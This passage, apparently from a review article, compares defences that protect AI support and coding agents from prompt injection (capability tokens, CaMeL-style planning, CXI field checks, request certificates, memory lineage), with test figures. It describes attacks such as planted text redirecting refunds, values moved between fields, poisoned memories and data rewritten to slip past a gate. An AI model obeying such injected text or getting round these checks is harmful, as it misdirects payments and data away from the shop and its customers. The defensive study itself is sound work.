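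The arrangement depends on who decides to issue the token. If the model could get one just by stating that a return was confirmed, the customer would only have to mislead the model one step earlier.

Zhang's full test of the software covered 33 tasks. All were completed safely, with 0/119 unauthorised effects and 0/119 false denials. In the main tests with real models, all 12 runs were safe and did what the user wanted. Zhang presents these as results for one configuration rather than general success rates, and doesn't claim that the system eliminates prompt injection. The results show that the software follows its rules on Zhang's own tasks.

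### Planning before reading the e-mail

A token limits what a misled model can do. Another approach keeps outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, a design from 2025, works this way. Santos-Grueiro summarises it as extracting the flow of control and data from a trusted request, then executing the resulting program with capability tokens. Suppose a customer writes that he has returned the kettle from order 4417 and would like his money back. For the support assistant, the approach would work roughly like this:

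1. A planning model reads the shop's instruction to settle refund requests that the returns desk has confirmed. It also sees the list of tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program that finds the order number, looks up the order and the return, and refunds the price to the original card if the return is confirmed.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the e-mail to a second model, which has no tools and may return only an order number. The second model returns 4417.
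3. The software labels 4417 as coming from the customer, and the price and card as coming from the shop's records. The labels stay with these values wherever the program uses them.
4. Before the refund, the software compares the labels with a policy. The order number may come from the customer if the order is his, but the amount and the card must come from the shop's records.
5. The returns desk has confirmed the return, so the software pays $60 to the card.

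If a stranger had planted a sentence telling the assistant to pay a different account, only the second model would have read it, and that model can return nothing but an order number. The grinder customer's request would stop at the last step because the returns desk has no record of his grinder.

The planner's program can't handle requests it wasn't written for. If the customer also wants to change his address and asks whether the kettle's replacement lid fits an older model, a refund program can't do either. The shop could let the second model choose from a fixed list of request types and write a program for each, but an unusual e-mail would still go to an employee.

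Separation also leaves gaps if nothing checks how the program uses the values it extracts. Santos-Grueiro built a simplified system with separate reading and writing steps and a record of permitted calls, but no check on individual fields. It rejected only 8 of 20 attacks. One type of successful attack moved a value approved for one field into another. He warns that the test isn't a direct comparison with CaMeL, which has its own checks.

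### Outside text can inform a call but not authorise it

Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) lets the model read everything and propose any action. Its check comes at the last moment before the harness runs the call. The basic rule concerns three things: *W*, text that an outsider can write or influence; *X*, a protected field such as the recipient of a refund; and *D*, a value that trusted software has checked and released for one particular field. The rule is

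*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

Outside text can't determine the value of a protected field unless trusted software has approved that value for that field. This applies whether the text was copied into the field or only influenced the choice of value.

CXI then creates a record *m* of the exact action and requires three kinds of authority for it:

Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*)

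The first condition is that every protected field has a valid source. The second is that the effect of any text another program will interpret, such as a command or a change to source code, has been approved. The third is that the call is allowed to happen now. Permission for the call works only once, so repeating the call requires new permission.

Binding all three to one record prevents an attacker from changing something after the check. The record includes the order's state at approval. If a stranger got the assistant to replace the card on order 4417 after the shop had approved the refund, the order would no longer match the record and the refund would fail. This check wouldn't catch a card replaced before approval, so the shop would also have to protect the card field in the tool that replaces cards.

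In 192 constructed cases, checking only the format of each call let all the unauthorised actions run. CXI blocked them all and still allowed the legitimate actions. The need for a check varied with the instructions the model received. In one test, open-weight models proposed unauthorised field values in 196 of 300 cases, and a prompt explaining the field rules reduced this to 67. In another test, with commercial models, such a prompt reduced the number of cases with unauthorised values from 85 of 400 to none.

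The clearest evidence on task completion comes from 400 programming tasks. With CXI on, the system completed 231 safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't interpret the model's output, 61 lacked authorisation, and 35 ran with authorisation but didn't solve the task. We can't tell how many of these failures CXI caused without results for the same tasks with the check turned off. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes, of which 199 ended in safe completion, but that total combines six defence settings, so it isn't a completion rate for CXI.

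The engineering work is easier to see. To cover 24 types of action, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields and write 141 tests for the software that approves values. His first audit found 18 mistakes, such as approvals accepted in ordinary language. An attacker could get around the check through any such mistake, or through any route to a tool that bypasses it.

### Permissions that last for one request

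Zhu and Wang's gateway bases permissions on the user's request, so it requires less knowledge of each field. It records each request in a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may affect and the limits on their effects. If the user asks only for a summary, the gateway hides the export tool from the model and refuses the call if the model names it anyway. A request to find duplicates and delete the one the user approves needs two certificates, and the gateway issues the second only after the user chooses a record.

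The certificate can come only from the user's own message. An attached document that tells the agent to export everything can still mislead the model, but it can't add exporting to the certificate.

A certificate never widens the account's permissions, but it keeps the agent to what the user wanted only if it is accurate, and a model may have helped write it. Zhu and Wang ran 34 invented tasks three times with each of three models. The gateway accepted some unsafe actions as drafts but let none finish. They conclude that the main remaining problem is how precise the certificates are.

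This approach is a poor fit for the support assistant. The shop is the user, and its request is a standing instruction to handle customers' e-mail, which includes refunds. A certificate based on that instruction would permit the grinder refund. To prevent that, the shop would have to issue a separate certificate for each ticket, based on facts such as a confirmed return, which would be close to issuing a capability token. The gateway would help more with a personal assistant, whose user asks for one thing at a time.

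### Tracing what a memory came from

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records where each saved memory came from, which a certificate that expires with the request can't do. Each entry carries a digital signature and links to the earlier entries or documents that influenced it. If one of those came from an outsider, the new entry is also labeled untrusted. The agent may still use the entry to answer questions, but a gate blocks any sensitive action that depends on it.

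Signatures alone wouldn't be enough to protect memory. When the assistant summarises a customer's e-mail and saves the summary, its signature is valid because it wrote the summary, even if the summary repeats a lie from the e-mail. In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three types of memory attack, and the full system stopped all three.

Ouyang and Hou also tested six banking cases from AgentDojo. Against an ordinary agent without the defence, the attack succeeded in one case. When they set up the agent to trust records returned by its tools, all six attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. The agent completed two of the six original tasks without the defence, two when the defence only refused dangerous calls, and four when it could replace the attacker's values with trusted ones, such as the recipient on a genuine bill. Six cases are too few for a reliable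 rate. In a separate test with memories carried between sessions, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in five of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it, although the true rate with the defence could be as high as 16 per cent.

The system takes well under a millisecond to write an entry or check one. The harder part is deciding how strongly one entry influenced another. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, and the untrusted label passes along a link only if the weight is above a threshold τ. In one of the paper's examples, the weight of the *k*th link is

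*w<sub>k</sub>* = 0.9 × 0.7<sup>*k*−1</sup>

With τ = 0.3, the label survives four summaries of summaries, because the fourth link has a weight of 0.31. The fifth has a weight of 0.22, so the label disappears and the default settings treat the memory as trusted. The same happens if the software never records a link.

Ouyang and Hou offer stricter settings that close these gaps. One blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded source, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that a user had saved directly. The shop would have to enter such reminders again or confirm them when the assistant acts on them.

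### Comparing the results

| Design | Test set | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro's field checks | 400 programming tasks | No unauthorised action observed | 231 completed, 61 stopped for lack of authorisation; loss unknown without a comparison |
| Zhu and Wang's request certificates | 306 trials on 34 invented tasks | No unsafe action completed; 9 to 27% of unsafe requests accepted as drafts | A "substantial" loss in the version that removes the drafts |
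| Ouyang and Hou's memory lineage | Six AgentDojo banking cases with a deliberately trusting agent | 6 of 6 without it, 0 of 6 with it | 2 of 6 completed without it, 2 to 4 of 6 with it |

The rows aren't a ranking of the designs, because each team chose its own tasks and definition of success. The tests also relied on prepared cases, as did the original tests of the 12 defeated defences. But these designs present an attacker with a different problem from a filter, which he can try to get past by rewording a sentence until one version works. If the recipient field accepts only the card on file, no wording will change the recipient, so he has to find a mistake in the policy or a route that avoids the check. Nobody has yet attacked these three designs persistently enough to show how often such mistakes exist.

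### Do strict designs make agents too limited?

People use agents to handle requests that nobody planned for, but every design here works by refusing something, which can make an agent much less useful. Zhang and colleagues found that AGATE, their gate for tool calls, refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. AGATE detects protected data by matching its text, so it can block legitimate copying. It can also miss real theft, because rewriting the data in a call's arguments got past the check. The strict provenance tracking that stopped all 108 data injections in the earlier tests also meant the agent could finish far fewer ordinary tasks.

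Users may turn off a control they find annoying, as some did by approving every tool in Visual Studio Code. A design that asks for confirmation too often can therefore be less safe in practice than a weaker one that people leave on.

Crude rules cause some of the loss, though. Ouyang and Hou tested two methods on 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted text appeared together. A rule that blocked every sensitive action after the agent had read untrusted text allowed none of them. Checking where each argument came from allowed nine, and both methods blocked all of the attacker's values. At the shop, sending refunds only to the original card barely inconveniences honest customers. The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as programming, where almost any file or command may be needed.

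Vendors have adopted parts of these designs more visibly than whole designs. Codex's sandbox boundary no longer depends on the model's output, and Vercel's corrected relay uses single-use authorisations, much as CXI does. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". But none of the 12 agent frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli reviewed had a deliberate defence against poisoned tool descriptions. AGATE works with three existing harnesses without changes to their code, so installation need not be the main obstacle to adoption.

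### A protection for each asset

The table lists the protection with the best evidence for each asset. Outputs have the weakest protection, because a misleading answer may not involve any action that a gate could block. A team with limited time could start with the caps and fixed destinations, which need no new research.

| Asset | Protection with the best evidence | What it costs | What it leaves open |
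|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Filtering records at retrieval, and Ouyang and Hou's lineage for saved memories | Verified identities for customers; some legitimate reminders need confirmation | False claims within one ticket, and memories whose source the software failed to record |
| Permissions | Caps enforced by the harness and single-use capability tokens, as in Zhang's system | Someone has to handle refunds above the cap and define when a token is due | Improper refunds below the cap if the shop's own records are wrong |
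| Tool authority | Santos-Grueiro's field checks | Engineers must classify every field and test every rule; some tasks stop unfinished | Mistakes in the rules, routes around the check, and authorised actions that are simply unwise |
| Control mechanisms | A check outside the model that blocks changes to protected settings, which held in all 72 of Hossain and Mahmud's requests; a log copy kept elsewhere | The owner must change those settings by hand | Shell access to the settings file, and events the harness never recorded |
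| Outputs | Displaying replies as plain text, keeping each claim's source visible, and rerunning suspicious cases without the suspect text | Extra runs and an employee's time | Biased answers that look normal and lead nobody to investigate |
| Capacity | Limits on steps per ticket and on waiting requests per verified customer | Long but legitimate tickets go to an employee | An attacker with many accounts, or a stolen key used outside the harness |
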